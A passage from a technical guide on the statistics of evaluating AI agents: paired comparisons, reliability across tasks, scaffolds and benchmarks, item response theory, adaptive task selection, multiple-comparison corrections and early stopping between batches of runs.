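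In the running example, suppose a second model has the same variances as the first and ρ is 0.8, so that σ_d² is 0.04. With 20 shared tasks and three repeats, the standard error of the gap is √((0.04 + 0.28/3)/20) ≈ 0.082. If each model attempted its own 20 tasks, it would be √(2 × (0.10 + 0.14/3)/20) ≈ 0.121. Both designs use 120 runs, but without sharing, each model would need 44 tasks to match the precision of the paired design. With one run per task, sharing also reduces the number of runs each model needs to detect a true gap of 0.10 from about 385 to about 260. For a fixed-benchmark claim, σ_d² drops out, and the standard error for the 20 tasks is √(0.28/60) ≈ 0.068.

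The evaluator needs ρ only for planning. Once the results are in, the paired standard error is the standard deviation of the N task differences divided by √N. The evaluator can estimate ρ from a pilot by dividing the covariance between the two models' task averages by the estimated σ_b². The ordinary correlation between those averages is too low because random variation between runs inflates the variance of each average. In the running example, if the true correlation is 0.8, the averages would correlate at only about 0.55 with three repeats and 0.33 with one.

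### Why comparisons reward repeats

Pairing removes most of the between-task variance and none of the run variance, so repeats do more for a comparison than for a single score. The variance ceiling becomes 1 + 2μ_w/σ_d², which is 8 in the running example, compared with 2.4 for one model's score. The best number of repeats changes too. A shared task costs c_p once and 2R runs at c_g each, and minimizing the variance for a fixed budget gives

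R* = √(μ_w c_p / (σ_d² c_g))

If adding a task uses as much of the budget as five runs, the best number of runs per task (R*) is about 4.2 for each model, compared with 2.6 when evaluating only one model. If adding unused tasks takes nothing from the budget, one run of each model per task is still best. But running each model three times per task then takes only 25% more runs to reach the same precision as running it once, compared with 83% more when estimating a single model's score.

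These gains depend on the correlation, as the table shows for the running example's other values.

| Correlation between models (ρ) | Standard error, 20 tasks × 3 repeats | Variance ceiling | R* if a task costs five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.121 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.103 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.093 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.082 | 8 | 4.2 |

Measured correlations suggest that 0.8 is plausible but slightly optimistic. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports an average correlation of 0.71 between models' success rates on each task. *DeltaScience* (2026), which tested 11 systems five times each on 65 scientific research tasks, reports 0.60. Both figures come from observed averages, which include run noise, so the true correlations are higher. If run noise on the scientific tasks resembled that in the running example, 0.60 would correspond to a true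 correlation of about 0.77. However, METR's figure fell to 0.38 after adjusting for each model's expected success on tasks of a given length. Models' success rates may therefore be much less correlated on a benchmark where every task takes about a day.

Wang shows the combined effect of pairing and averaging on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of them, a difference must reach about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant without either method. Pairing alone or averaging repeated answers alone lowers that to about 8 points, because each leaves in place the variance that the other reduces. Using both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points. Across many benchmarks, Wang found that run variance usually exceeded the variance of the true gap once models were paired, at least at the higher temperatures that evaluators normally use. The difference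 is largest for closely related models. For two training runs that started from the same model, the standard error on SWE-bench Verified due to the choice of problems was about a sixth of that due to chance in the answers.

Overlapping intervals for individual scores on a leaderboard are not evidence that two models are equal. In *DeltaScience*, each system's 95% interval extends 9 or 10 points either side of its score, mostly because of the choice of tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 61.3, with an interval from 51.3 to 70.6. Many of the systems' intervals overlap, yet the paired interval for the difference in scores excludes zero for 45 of the 55 pairs.

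### Ranking models or ranking systems

Even on shared tasks, a comparison measures each model together with its scaffold, which is enough for someone choosing an agent. The claim that one model is better at research than another is broader, because it implies that the model would also do better in other scaffolds.

Evidence is mixed on whether the order of models in one scaffold would hold in another. Moving the model HY4 from one scaffold to another changed its *DeltaScience* score by 11.0 points, more than changing the model within a scaffold did. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models in four scaffolds on τ-bench, and their order changed with the scaffold. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold and came last in another. But each model attempted only 15 tasks per scaffold, once each, so many of the changes in order depended on one or two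 tasks and could easily be due to chance.

Other studies found smaller effects. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that changing the scaffold moved a model's success rate by at most 8 points, and only the largest change was distinguishable from zero. However, changing the scaffold altered the number of tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40, which matters for the budget. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks, in which the ranking of agents stayed stable although their scores became harder to predict.

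A scaffold can change how models rank even when its average effect is small. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four safety benchmarks, directly and in three scaffolds. The scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes. Yet on a test of whether models flatter the user, a scaffold that splits each question into parts lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. To judge whether a ranking will hold across scaffolds, the evaluator has to measure this model-by-scaffold interaction separately from the scaffold's average effect.

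### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, which educational researchers developed to study test scores, provides a way to do this. The evaluator first names the object of measurement, which is whatever the evaluation is meant to rank. The conditions under which it is measured, such as tasks, scaffolds and benchmarks, are called facets. Two facets are crossed if every level of one appears with every level of the other, as when every model attempts every task. Tasks are usually nested within benchmarks, because each task belongs to only one.

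The theory splits the variance of scores into a part for each facet and each interaction. It then compares the differences the evaluator wants to measure with those that could change the order by accident:

reliability = variance between objects / (variance between objects + error variance)

The result lies between 0 and 1. It equals the squared correlation between the objects' scores in this evaluation and the average scores they would get across all the conditions the claim covers.

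In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy and colleagues apply the theory to agents. If every model attempts N tasks in each of S scaffolds, the reliability of the model ranking is

σ_M² / (σ_M² + σ_MT²/N + σ_MS²/S + σ_e²/(NS))

Here σ_M² is the variance between models, σ_MT² the model-by-task interaction and σ_MS² the model-by-scaffold interaction. The last term, σ_e², contains run variance and any advantage specific to one combination of model, task and scaffold. The average difficulty of a task and the average quality of a scaffold do not appear, because they shift all the models equally. The same cancellation occurs in a paired comparison, where σ_d² is twice σ_MT².

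Suppose the models in the running example have true success rates with a standard deviation of 0.10 (σ_M² = 0.01), model-by-scaffold effects have a standard deviation of 0.05, and there is no three-way interaction. The correlation of 0.8 gives σ_MT² = 0.02. The table compares ways of allocating runs for each model, with three repeats throughout.

| Design | Runs per model | Reliability of the model ranking |
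|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks, one scaffold | 60 | 0.63 |
| 40 tasks, one scaffold | 120 | 0.71 |
| 20 tasks, two scaffolds | 120 | 0.75 |
| Unlimited tasks, one scaffold | unlimited | 0.80 |

The second scaffold is more useful than 20 more tasks, because σ_MS²/S does not shrink as N grows. With one scaffold, reliability cannot exceed 0.80, however many tasks are added.

If an evaluation measures the whole system, differences between scaffolds count as signal. The numerator of the reliability coefficient becomes σ_M² + σ_S² + σ_MS², where σ_S² is the variance between scaffolds, and only the terms that depend on tasks remain as error. The same data can then give a much higher reliability, but it supports a narrower claim.

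### Measured reliability on 22 benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues analyzed 30,859 runs on 22 benchmarks. About 97% of the runs came from the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covered 54 models and 13 scaffolds, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model. The rest came from the Harbor Index, a collection of difficult tasks from many benchmarks. They fitted a statistical model to the success or failure of each run and estimated the variances on a log-odds scale. The table shows the results for the nine leaderboard benchmarks.

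| Benchmark | Tasks | Scaffolds | Reliability for systems | Reliability for models | For models, with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing papers' results) | 45 | 3 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | 102 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 3 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
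| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software repair) | 50 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| AssistantBench (web research) | 33 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Online Mind2Web (web navigation) | 300 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Reliability ranges from 0.94 to 0.99 for systems and from 0.15 to 0.84 for models. Even an unlimited number of tasks would raise reliability for models by at most 0.097. Online Mind2Web already has 300 tasks, and its model ranking is still the least reliable of the nine benchmarks.

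The three benchmarks closest to research work have the highest reliability for models, which is encouraging for evaluators of research agents. But SciCode's reliability should be treated with caution because every model scored below 10% on it, and Hardy and colleagues note that their log-odds scale gives higher reliabilities than the percentage scale when many scores are that low.

Adding tasks brings only a small gain on benchmarks that already have dozens of them, but a research evaluation may have only ten, and adding more can then improve reliability a good deal. The reliability formula and the figures for CORE-Bench Hard imply that cutting it from 45 tasks to ten would lower the reliability for models from 0.84 to about 0.70. For τ-bench Airline, cutting from 50 tasks to ten would lower it from 0.57 to about 0.36.

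High reliability does not make the scores themselves dependable. For a claim that an agent clears a threshold, the average difficulty of the tasks and the average quality of the scaffolds also count as error. Hardy and colleagues found that reliability measured this way, called absolute reliability, was lower on all nine benchmarks and close to zero on several. High reliability also does not guarantee the order of closely ranked models. In their analysis, many neighboring models had close to an even chance of being in either order.

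### Spreading tasks over several benchmarks

A model may do well on one benchmark for reasons that do not carry over to others. This model-by-benchmark interaction is another source of error in claims about agentic work in general, and only adding benchmarks reduces it. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of the model ranking from 0.44 to 0.75.

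The full set of runs on the nine benchmarks cost more than $47,000. By the same analysis, a balanced selection of tasks would give comparable reliability for about $19,000. The largest projected saving, 83%, comes from running only about 14 tasks per benchmark for $8,144, with a slightly lower reliability target of 0.71. In a check with 15 random tasks per benchmark, the resulting ranking correlated at 0.93 with the full one, but the same model came first in only 83% of the samples, and models moved by about four places on average. A selection this small is therefore better suited to ranking the 54 models roughly than to identifying the best one.

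These projections depend on very few scaffolds. Each benchmark had two or three, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appeared on only one benchmark, so the standard deviation of the model-by-scaffold interaction could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.61 on the log-odds scale. With nine benchmarks, one scaffold and unlimited tasks, the published variance estimates give a reliability of about 0.76. Raising only the interaction's standard deviation from the bottom of its interval to the top lowers reliability from 0.90 to 0.58. The published estimates imply that a second scaffold would raise reliability from 0.76 to about 0.84. Adding one may therefore be the best use of further money, but the data do not establish this.

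The calculation also assumes that all effects are independent and that every benchmark is an equally informative draw from a wider population. Real benchmarks overlap. If a model that does well on one coding benchmark tends to do well on the next, adding the second averages out less error than the formula predicts. Benchmarks also differ in how well they separate models. Hardy and colleagues found that removing CORE-Bench Hard reduced the projected reliability more than removing any other benchmark.

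Finally, the comparison between one benchmark and nine leaves out the cost of setting up the other eight. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that setup takes a person-week per benchmark. At $3,000 a week, this would add $24,000, about three times the $8,144 for the runs. Their common software cuts the work to hours, but research benchmarks that need their own GPU environments and baselines are likely to take closer to a week. For a small research evaluation, adding a second scaffold to existing tasks may therefore be a better use of the budget.

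In some research evaluations, the language model that grades the work is another facet. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, decomposed 350,000 grades and found a similar ceiling on reliability. If a single grader favors certain systems, adding tasks cannot remove that preference. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, a single grader from a panel of six current models could not reach a reliability of 0.80 with any number of questions. Asking the grader to choose between two answers almost removed the ceiling, although an answer won 8.6 percentage points more often when shown first than when shown second.

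Anand also gives a reason to report the smallest detectable gap alongside a reliability coefficient. The coefficient depends on the variance between the systems compared, which is hard to estimate from a handful of systems. The detectable gap depends only on the error variance, which is estimated from thousands of grades. In Anand's data, the interval around the detectable gap was about ±7%, while the interval around the variance between systems was wider than the estimate itself. With only six models, Gringras estimated a reliability of 0.25 with an interval from 0 to 0.88. The coefficient also falls when the models compared are more alike, even if the measurements are just as precise. In the running example, with 20 tasks and one scaffold, halving the spread between the models would cut the reliability from 0.63 to 0.30.

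### The cost of adding a model

Each additional model needs the full set of runs, unless the evaluator drops weaker models partway through. With 20 tasks and three repeats, that means 60 runs, or 600 H100-hours, plus the model's fees. Adding a model requires no further spending on building tasks.

Each added model also increases the number of comparisons and therefore the risk of a false positive. M models form M(M − 1)/2 pairs. The Bonferroni correction, a simple safeguard, divides the tolerated error rate of 5% by the number of pairs. The table shows its effect on the running example's paired comparisons, with 20 tasks and three repeats per model.

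| Models | Pairs | Total runs | Gap needed to declare a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 120 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 3 | 180 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 10 | 300 | 0.23 |
| 9 | 36 | 540 | 0.26 |

Going from two models to five thus multiplies the total number of runs by 2.5 and makes each comparison less sensitive. Keeping an 80% chance of detecting the same true gap between a given pair would take about 70% more runs per model. An evaluator who only wants to compare four new models with one baseline makes four comparisons instead of ten, and the gap needed falls from 0.23 to 0.20. The evaluator has to choose those comparisons before seeing the results, because picking the most interesting pairs afterwards brings back the false positives.

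Holm's method is slightly more powerful than Bonferroni's correction. The evaluator sorts the p-values, tests the smallest against 5% divided by the number of pairs, the next against 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold. *evalci* (2026) applied it to nine models' published scores on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. Of the eight pairs of neighbors in the ranking, three did not differ significantly, including one pair 1.3 points apart. The analysis had only total scores, so it could not compare the models question by question, which might have separated some of these pairs. Even so, researchers cannot expect an evaluation with 20 tasks to put nine similar models in order.

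A leaderboard can report a range of ranks for each model instead of a single rank. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) calculate this range by counting how many models are significantly better than a given model and how many are significantly worse. For example, if a model is significantly better than two of four other models and significantly worse than none, its rank is between first and third. In their simulations where some models were tied, these intervals contained the true ranks about 98% of the time, compared with 66% for intervals from simple resampling.

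Their method can also predict a model's rank on a new task by combining its rank intervals from the tasks already tested. This is harder when runs are expensive, because three repeats can rarely separate two models on a single task. An evaluator of research agents can more realistically apply the counting method to differences averaged over all the tasks. In the running example with five models, any two whose averages are within 0.23 of each other would then remain unordered.

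## Running fewer, more informative tasks

In the running example, comparing five models on 20 shared tasks with three repeats takes 300 runs, or 3,000 H100-hours. An evaluator can use fewer runs by leaving out tasks whose results are easy to predict. If every earlier model solved a task, the next one probably will too, so running it adds little to a ranking. Evaluators can therefore use past models' results to choose tasks, but doing so also changes what the score means.

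### Item response theory

Item response theory is a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty b on the same scale. In the two-parameter version, which Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, trace to work from 1968, the probability of success is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty, b, succeeds half the time. The discrimination, a, determines how steeply the probability of success rises with ability. A model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time if a is 1 and 95% of the time if a is 3. The evaluator estimates a and b for each task from past models' successes and failures, and usually sets the scale so that those models' abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

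Fisher information measures how much one run narrows the estimate of θ. It is the squared slope of the curve divided by the variance of the outcome. The slope is aP(1 − P) and the variance is P(1 − P), so

information = a²P(1 − P)

A task with P = 0.5 provides 0.25a² of information, and a task with P = 0.95 provides 0.0475a², so one run of the first is worth about five runs of the second. Tasks with P = 0.5 are the most informative even though they have the highest run variance, because the success rate changes fastest with ability there and the squared slope outweighs the extra noise.

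Information adds up over runs, and the standard error of θ is 1/√(total information). With a = 1, 60 runs give a standard error of 0.26 on tasks at P = 0.5 and 0.59 on tasks at P = 0.95.

### Adaptive testing

Adaptive testing uses this formula to choose tasks one at a time:

1. The evaluator starts with a guess at the model's ability, usually the average of past models.
2. Software calculates the information that each unused task would provide at the current estimate and picks the most informative.
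3. The model attempts the task, and the software updates the estimate. If the starting guess is a standard normal distribution and the first task has a = 1 and b = 0, a success raises the estimate from 0 to 0.41, and a failure lowers it to −0.41.
4. Testing stops once the standard error falls below a limit set in advance. Otherwise the loop returns to step 2.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, applied this loop to five question-and-answer benchmarks. They estimated each question's properties from the answers of more than 3,000 models, using a curve with a third parameter for lucky guesses. To avoid overusing a few questions, their software picks at random from the five most informative. The table compares adaptive testing, with a target standard error of 0.1, to 100 random questions scored using the same curves. The results are for models they had set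 aside.

| Benchmark | Questions available | Average questions used | Ability error (adaptive / random) | Accuracy error in points (adaptive / random) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 41 | 0.157 / 0.240 | 2.0 / 2.4 |
| WinoGrande | 1,045 | 70 | 0.155 / 0.167 | 4.8 / 4.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 627 | 48 | 0.064 / 0.103 | 2.3 / 2.1 |

Adaptive selection used over 99% fewer questions than the full HellaSwag set, but only 30% to 59% fewer than a random sample of 100, which estimates accuracy almost as well. The stated precision was also too optimistic on two of the three benchmarks. A standard error of 0.1 should produce an average error of about 0.08, but Li and colleagues measured twice that on HellaSwag and WinoGrande.

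The savings also depend on questions that separate models sharply. A standard error of 0.1 requires a total information of 100, so 41 questions must provide about 2.4 each, and each needs a discrimination of at least 3 to do so. With a discrimination of a = 1, even a standard error of 0.3 would take 45 runs on tasks whose difficulty perfectly matched the model's ability, or 450 H100-hours in the running example.

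In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) replayed adaptive testing on SWE-bench Verified with 30 held-out agents, each a combination of a model and a scaffold. They forecast each agent's ability by adding a value for the model to a value for the scaffold, both estimated from other agents. This forecast, made before any run, was about as accurate as an estimate from ten random tasks. By about 40 tasks, adaptive and random selection did equally well. Research evaluations usually have fewer than 40 tasks, so an early advantage would be valuable. But the forecast needs past results for both the model and the scaffold, so it cannot help with a newly released model.

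Adaptive testing is also slow when runs are long, because it has to wait for each result before choosing the next run. Morikawa and colleagues' method for allocating repeats is slow for the same reason.

### Keeping only tasks of middling difficulty

A simpler method selects tasks once, from past results, before any new run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) keeps only tasks with a historical pass rate between 30% and 70%. If a new model passes tasks at their historical rates, a task at either end of that range provides 84% of the maximum information possible for a task with its discrimination.

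The study covered seven benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and Terminal-Bench 2.0, where 101 agents had attempted 89 command-line tasks. To simulate the arrival of a new agent, Ndzomga chose tasks without using the results of one agent, of every agent with a certain scaffold, or of all later agents. Ndzomga then tested whether the chosen tasks ranked agents in the same order as the full benchmark.

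On seven of the eight benchmarks, the filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. In the published results for these seven, the remaining tasks had an average rank correlation of 0.94 with the full benchmark. The correlation was 0.88 for random subsets of the same size and for subsets spread evenly over levels of difficulty, and 0.86 for a greedy search for the most predictive tasks. Results from random subsets also varied widely. On CORE-Bench Hard, 14 random tasks gave correlations from 0.59 to 0.91, while the filter averaged 0.90.

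These correlations probably overstate how well any of the methods would work with fresh runs, because the results on the chosen tasks also count toward the full score. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, for example, the filter kept 21 of 50 tasks, so 42% of the full score came from the same runs as the subset's score.

The filter preserves rankings better than scores. Even with the best selection method for each benchmark, subset results predicted 90% of the variation in full scores for a new agent but only 65% for a new scaffold. Ndzomga therefore recommends reporting either rankings alone from a filtered benchmark or a predicted full score with an interval.

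The method also needs enough tasks in the middle band. It failed on SciCode, where only four of the 65 tasks qualified. It needs data from five to ten past agents to start and from about 15 to give stable results. If an evaluator has to run ten agents on every task just to set up a filter that removes 58% of the tasks, the filter must be used on 18 more agents before it has saved as many runs as the setup took.

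A task with a middling pass rate may still be uninformative. Half of past agents may have solved it because it separates strong agents from weak ones, because every agent solves it half the time, or because its scoring rule is faulty. Land and Bikel looked for faulty answer keys by finding questions on which stronger models did worse. Of the 200 most suspicious questions in their collection, 95% had wrong reference answers, according to a panel of strong models. A simpler check is whether the agents that solved a task also did better on the others. Li and colleagues removed questions for which this correlation was below 0.1.

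### How much of a benchmark a decision needs

Conclusions about particular pairs of agents can be wrong even when the rank correlation is high. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) measured how much of a benchmark an evaluator must run to reach the same conclusion about two agents as they would from running all of it.

Huang took public results for completed benchmarks and revealed the tasks in many simulated orders. After each additional 5% of tasks, a decision rule compared the two agents on the tasks revealed so far. It resampled those tasks with replacement, usually 200 times, and reached a conclusion only if at least 95% of the resamples agreed. The partial run could fail in four ways, each with its own limit:

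- **False accept:** the partial run favors agent A, but the completed benchmark does not. The limit is 5% of comparisons in which the completed benchmark does not favor A.
- **False reject:** the partial run rejects A, but the completed benchmark favors it. The limit is 5% of comparisons in which the completed benchmark favors A.
- **Coverage failure:** the rule reaches a conclusion before the revealed tasks include every group of tasks in roughly its proper share. For SWE-bench, the groups are the code repositories that the problems come from. The limit is 5% of all comparisons.
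- **Unresolved comparison:** the budget runs out before the rule reaches a conclusion. The limit is 25% of all comparisons.

The table shows, for each lead required of A, the smallest share of tasks that met all four limits. AppWorld tests agents that operate everyday apps by writing code, and SWE-bench Lite is a set of 300 software problems.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Pairs of agents | Any lead | Lead above 5 points | Lead above 10 points |
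|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 585 | 153 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| τ-bench | 278 | 6 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | about 496 | 78 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | 276 | not met at 95% | 55% | 35% |

Unresolved comparisons were a bigger obstacle than wrong conclusions. With a quarter of the tasks, the rule met the error and coverage limits on both SWE-bench sets, but it left 56% of comparisons unresolved on Lite and 94% on Verified. On Lite, 27% were still unresolved with 95% of the tasks.

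This is partly because the rule is strict. When Huang let each repository fall one task short of its share, 75% of Lite was enough. The resampling also treats the revealed tasks as draws from an unlimited supply. Once 95% of the tasks are known, the uncertainty about the full set is only about 22% (√0.05) of what the resampling implies. A rule that accounted for the small number of remaining tasks would probably have resolved more comparisons.

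Huang's target is the recorded result, including any luck in the original runs. Expected performance on the same benchmark is a different target, because rerunning the whole benchmark could reverse the order of some of the most closely matched agents. Matching the record exactly may therefore be of little use to an evaluator who wants to know which agent is better.

### Applying these methods to research benchmarks

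Research benchmarks have few tasks to spare. RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering problems, has seven, ResearchGym has five and PaperBench has 20, while the smallest sufficient budget in Huang's replay was about 70. *cua-speedrun* also suggests that small benchmarks have little room for cuts. For each of four computer-use benchmarks, it looked for the smallest subset of tasks whose results had a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with the full results, measured on agents not used to choose the subset. It kept 50 of 295 tasks, 38 of 184 and 26 of 143 on the three larger benchmarks, but 52 of 63 on the smallest. If past pass rates were spread like the success rates in the running example, again assuming a beta distribution, the 30–70% filter would keep only about six of 20 tasks.

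Hugging Face reports that selecting which tasks to run can make question-and-answer benchmarks 100 to 200 times cheaper and agent benchmarks 2 to 3.5 times cheaper. It lists no general method for benchmarks that involve training models.

Few past models are available either. If five past agents are each run once, the filter would discard a task with a true pass rate of 0.5 about 38% of the time, because zero, one, four or five of them would happen to solve it. With ten agents, the figure is 11%. Ge and colleagues point out that results for individual tasks are not public for many major agent benchmarks, including MLE-bench, PaperBench and RE-Bench.

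They also tried predicting a task's difficulty from its instructions, code, tests and reference solution. They measured how often a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure. On a coding benchmark left out of training, the figure was 70% for their best method, 57% for a baseline that used only each model's past success rate, and 91% for curves fitted to the full results. Such predictions could help an evaluator avoid building tasks that are obviously too easy or too hard, but they are too rough to replace a pilot.

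Many research tasks have continuous scores, but Ndzomga's filter and Ge and colleagues' curves assume pass-or-fail results. The principle behind Fisher information still applies. A task is informative if its expected score changes a lot with ability compared with how much an agent's score varies between runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's flight-delay task is not very informative by this standard, because scores varied more between identical runs than between the agents' averages. Converting scores to pass or fail would make the formulas usable, but would discard differences among scores on the same side of the cutoff.

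Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, tested question selection on continuous scores for document summaries. Their method selects questions that predict the total score without duplicating one another. It did not consistently beat a search through 10,000 random subsets.

When tasks need different amounts of compute, the evaluator should compare information per GPU-hour. Suppose one task has P = 0.5 and takes 24 hours, and another has P = 0.9 and takes four. If both have equal discrimination, the easier task provides about twice as much information per hour (0.09/4 against 0.25/24). Choosing tasks by cost alone is risky, however. In Huang's replay of τ-bench, the cheapest quarter of tasks used only 11.5% of the money but never covered the required groups. It also led to the wrong conclusion in four of the five comparisons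 where one agent led by more than five points.

### When new models outgrow the old tasks

Past results are least useful for a model much stronger than its predecessors, which may be the model an evaluator most wants to measure. Bowyer and colleagues warn against using their subsets for models far outside the original range, because such models may pass or fail every chosen question. Li and colleagues estimated question properties for ARC, a science test, from models released before May 2024, then tested later ones. The average error in estimated ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random. This loss of accuracy is modest, but people running AI research evaluations have far fewer past models to use and may face larger jumps in ability.

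METR measures a task's difficulty by how long humans take to complete it, which avoids relying on past models. It fits a similar S-shaped curve for each agent and finds the task length at which the agent would succeed half the time. This estimate still requires tasks near that length, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When an agent solves nearly every task, that length lies beyond most of the data, and small changes in the results or the shape of the curve can change the estimate a lot.

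Choosing a subset cannot solve this problem if every available task is too easy. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time on every task, the evaluator needs about five times as many runs to estimate its ability as precisely as with tasks of the same discrimination that it solves half the time. The evaluator therefore needs harder tasks. Until those are built, the evaluator should keep some tasks that no past model has solved, even though the filter would discard them, because they may be the only ones that can separate two strong new models.

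### Random subsets or chosen ones

*Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared random subsets with learned selection on 70 benchmarks, using results from only five past models. On ten agent benchmarks, random subsets containing 20% of the tasks missed the full-benchmark score by an average of 3.65 percentage points, compared with 3.80 and 3.90 for the two best learned methods. Random subsets also beat these methods when the past models were older than the new ones, scored lower or came from different families.

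This result is compatible with Ndzomga's because the two studies mainly measure different things. The middle-difficulty filter is used to rank agents, while a random subset gives an unbiased estimate of the score. However, a random subset can be unusually easy by chance. Models tend to succeed on the same tasks, so an easy subset raises all their scores together, and testing more models does not average out the error. This shared shift mostly cancels when models are compared on the same subset.

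Ling and colleagues propose a way to avoid the unluckiest subsets. The evaluator draws 128 random subsets from tasks that a few past models have already been run on, then picks the subset on which those models' average scores are closest to their averages on the larger set. On the agent benchmarks, this reduced the average error from 3.65 to 3.14 points. Stratified sampling has a similar purpose: the evaluator groups the tasks by subject or past difficulty and draws at random from each group in proportion to its size.

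An evaluator with 20 research tasks and a few past results should usually run all 20. If the budget is too small for that, running every model on the same random or stratified subset is a safer default than selecting tasks adaptively. The middle-difficulty filter is better suited to ranking a stream of similar agents on a larger benchmark. The runs saved by dropping tasks can be used to repeat the remaining ones, divided equally or unequally.

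### What a score on chosen tasks means

An evaluator who runs a random or stratified subset of tasks can still make a fixed-benchmark claim about the full set, with a wider error bar for the tasks left out. The raw score on deliberately chosen tasks supports neither that claim nor a new-task claim. For example, an agent that scores 50% on tasks of medium difficulty could have almost any score on the full benchmark, depending on how many easy and hard tasks the evaluator excluded.

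Adaptive testing goes further by giving each model different tasks. Suppose model A solves half of a set of tasks with difficulty −1, and model B solves half of a set with difficulty +1. Their raw scores are equal, but their estimated abilities are −1 and +1. With a = 1, the curve predicts that on tasks of difficulty 0, A would succeed 27% of the time and B 73%. The conclusion that B is better depends entirely on the difficulty estimates, since the two models never attempted the same task.

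The ability scale has no natural zero. As Land and Bikel explain, adding the same constant to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. Scores from two separate calibrations are therefore comparable only if some models or tasks appear in both. The comparison also assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every model. If model B is good at training models and model A is good at debugging, a single ability score cannot describe both, and the ranking may depend on which tasks the software chose.

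An evaluator can test these assumptions by giving all models the same few randomly chosen tasks and comparing the results with the curve's predictions. The evaluator should report the selection rule, the past models used to estimate difficulty, and the results on the shared tasks. Adaptive methods can also give valid intervals for the full-benchmark score without relying on the curve, if every task has a known chance of selection and the analysis weights the results accordingly.

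## Reviewing results between batches of runs

An evaluator with 24 GPUs has to split 120 ten-hour runs into five batches, so new results arrive about every ten hours. Stopping as soon as the answer seems clear could save hundreds of H100-hours. But ordinary significance tests and confidence intervals assume that the number of runs did not depend on the results, and early stopping breaks that assumption.

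The running example compares two models on 20 shared tasks with three repeats. Each batch covers four randomly chosen tasks, with all three repeats by both models. For a claim about new tasks, the standard error of the gap between the models is 0.183 after the first batch and 0.082 after the fifth.

### How extra looks create false positives

Suppose two models are equally good, and the evaluator stops at the first batch after which the gap between their scores exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The first look gives a false positive 5% of the time. The second adds about three percentage points, because some gaps that were too small after one batch exceed the threshold after two. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe studied this inflation in 1969. With five equally spaced looks, the overall false-positive rate is about 14%. This is lower than the 23% that five independent tests would give, because successive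 looks share most of their data.

The false positive rate keeps rising with more looks. McPherson calculated that ten looks raise it to nearly 20%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. Patra and Jha simulated a study with 100 looks and found a rate of 37.6%. With unlimited looks, the rate approaches 100%.

### Stricter thresholds for planned looks

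A group-sequential design sets a threshold stricter than p < 0.05 at each planned look at the results, so that the false-positive rate over all the looks stays at 5%. Statisticians developed these designs for clinical trials. With five looks, Pocock's version uses p < 0.0158 every time, while the O'Brien–Fleming version starts at about p < 0.000005 and relaxes to p < 0.0417 at the last look. The table converts both sets of thresholds into critical values, in standard errors, and into the measured gap that the example would need.

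| Batches finished | Runs | Gap needed without adjustment | Pocock: critical value (gap) | O'Brien–Fleming: critical value (gap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 0.36 | 2.41 (0.44) | 4.56 (0.83) |
| 2 | 48 | 0.25 | 2.41 (0.31) | 3.23 (0.42) |
| 3 | 72 | 0.21 | 2.41 (0.25) | 2.63 (0.28) |
| 4 | 96 | 0.18 | 2.41 (0.22) | 2.28 (0.21) |
| 5 | 120 | 0.16 | 2.41 (0.20) | 2.04 (0.17) |

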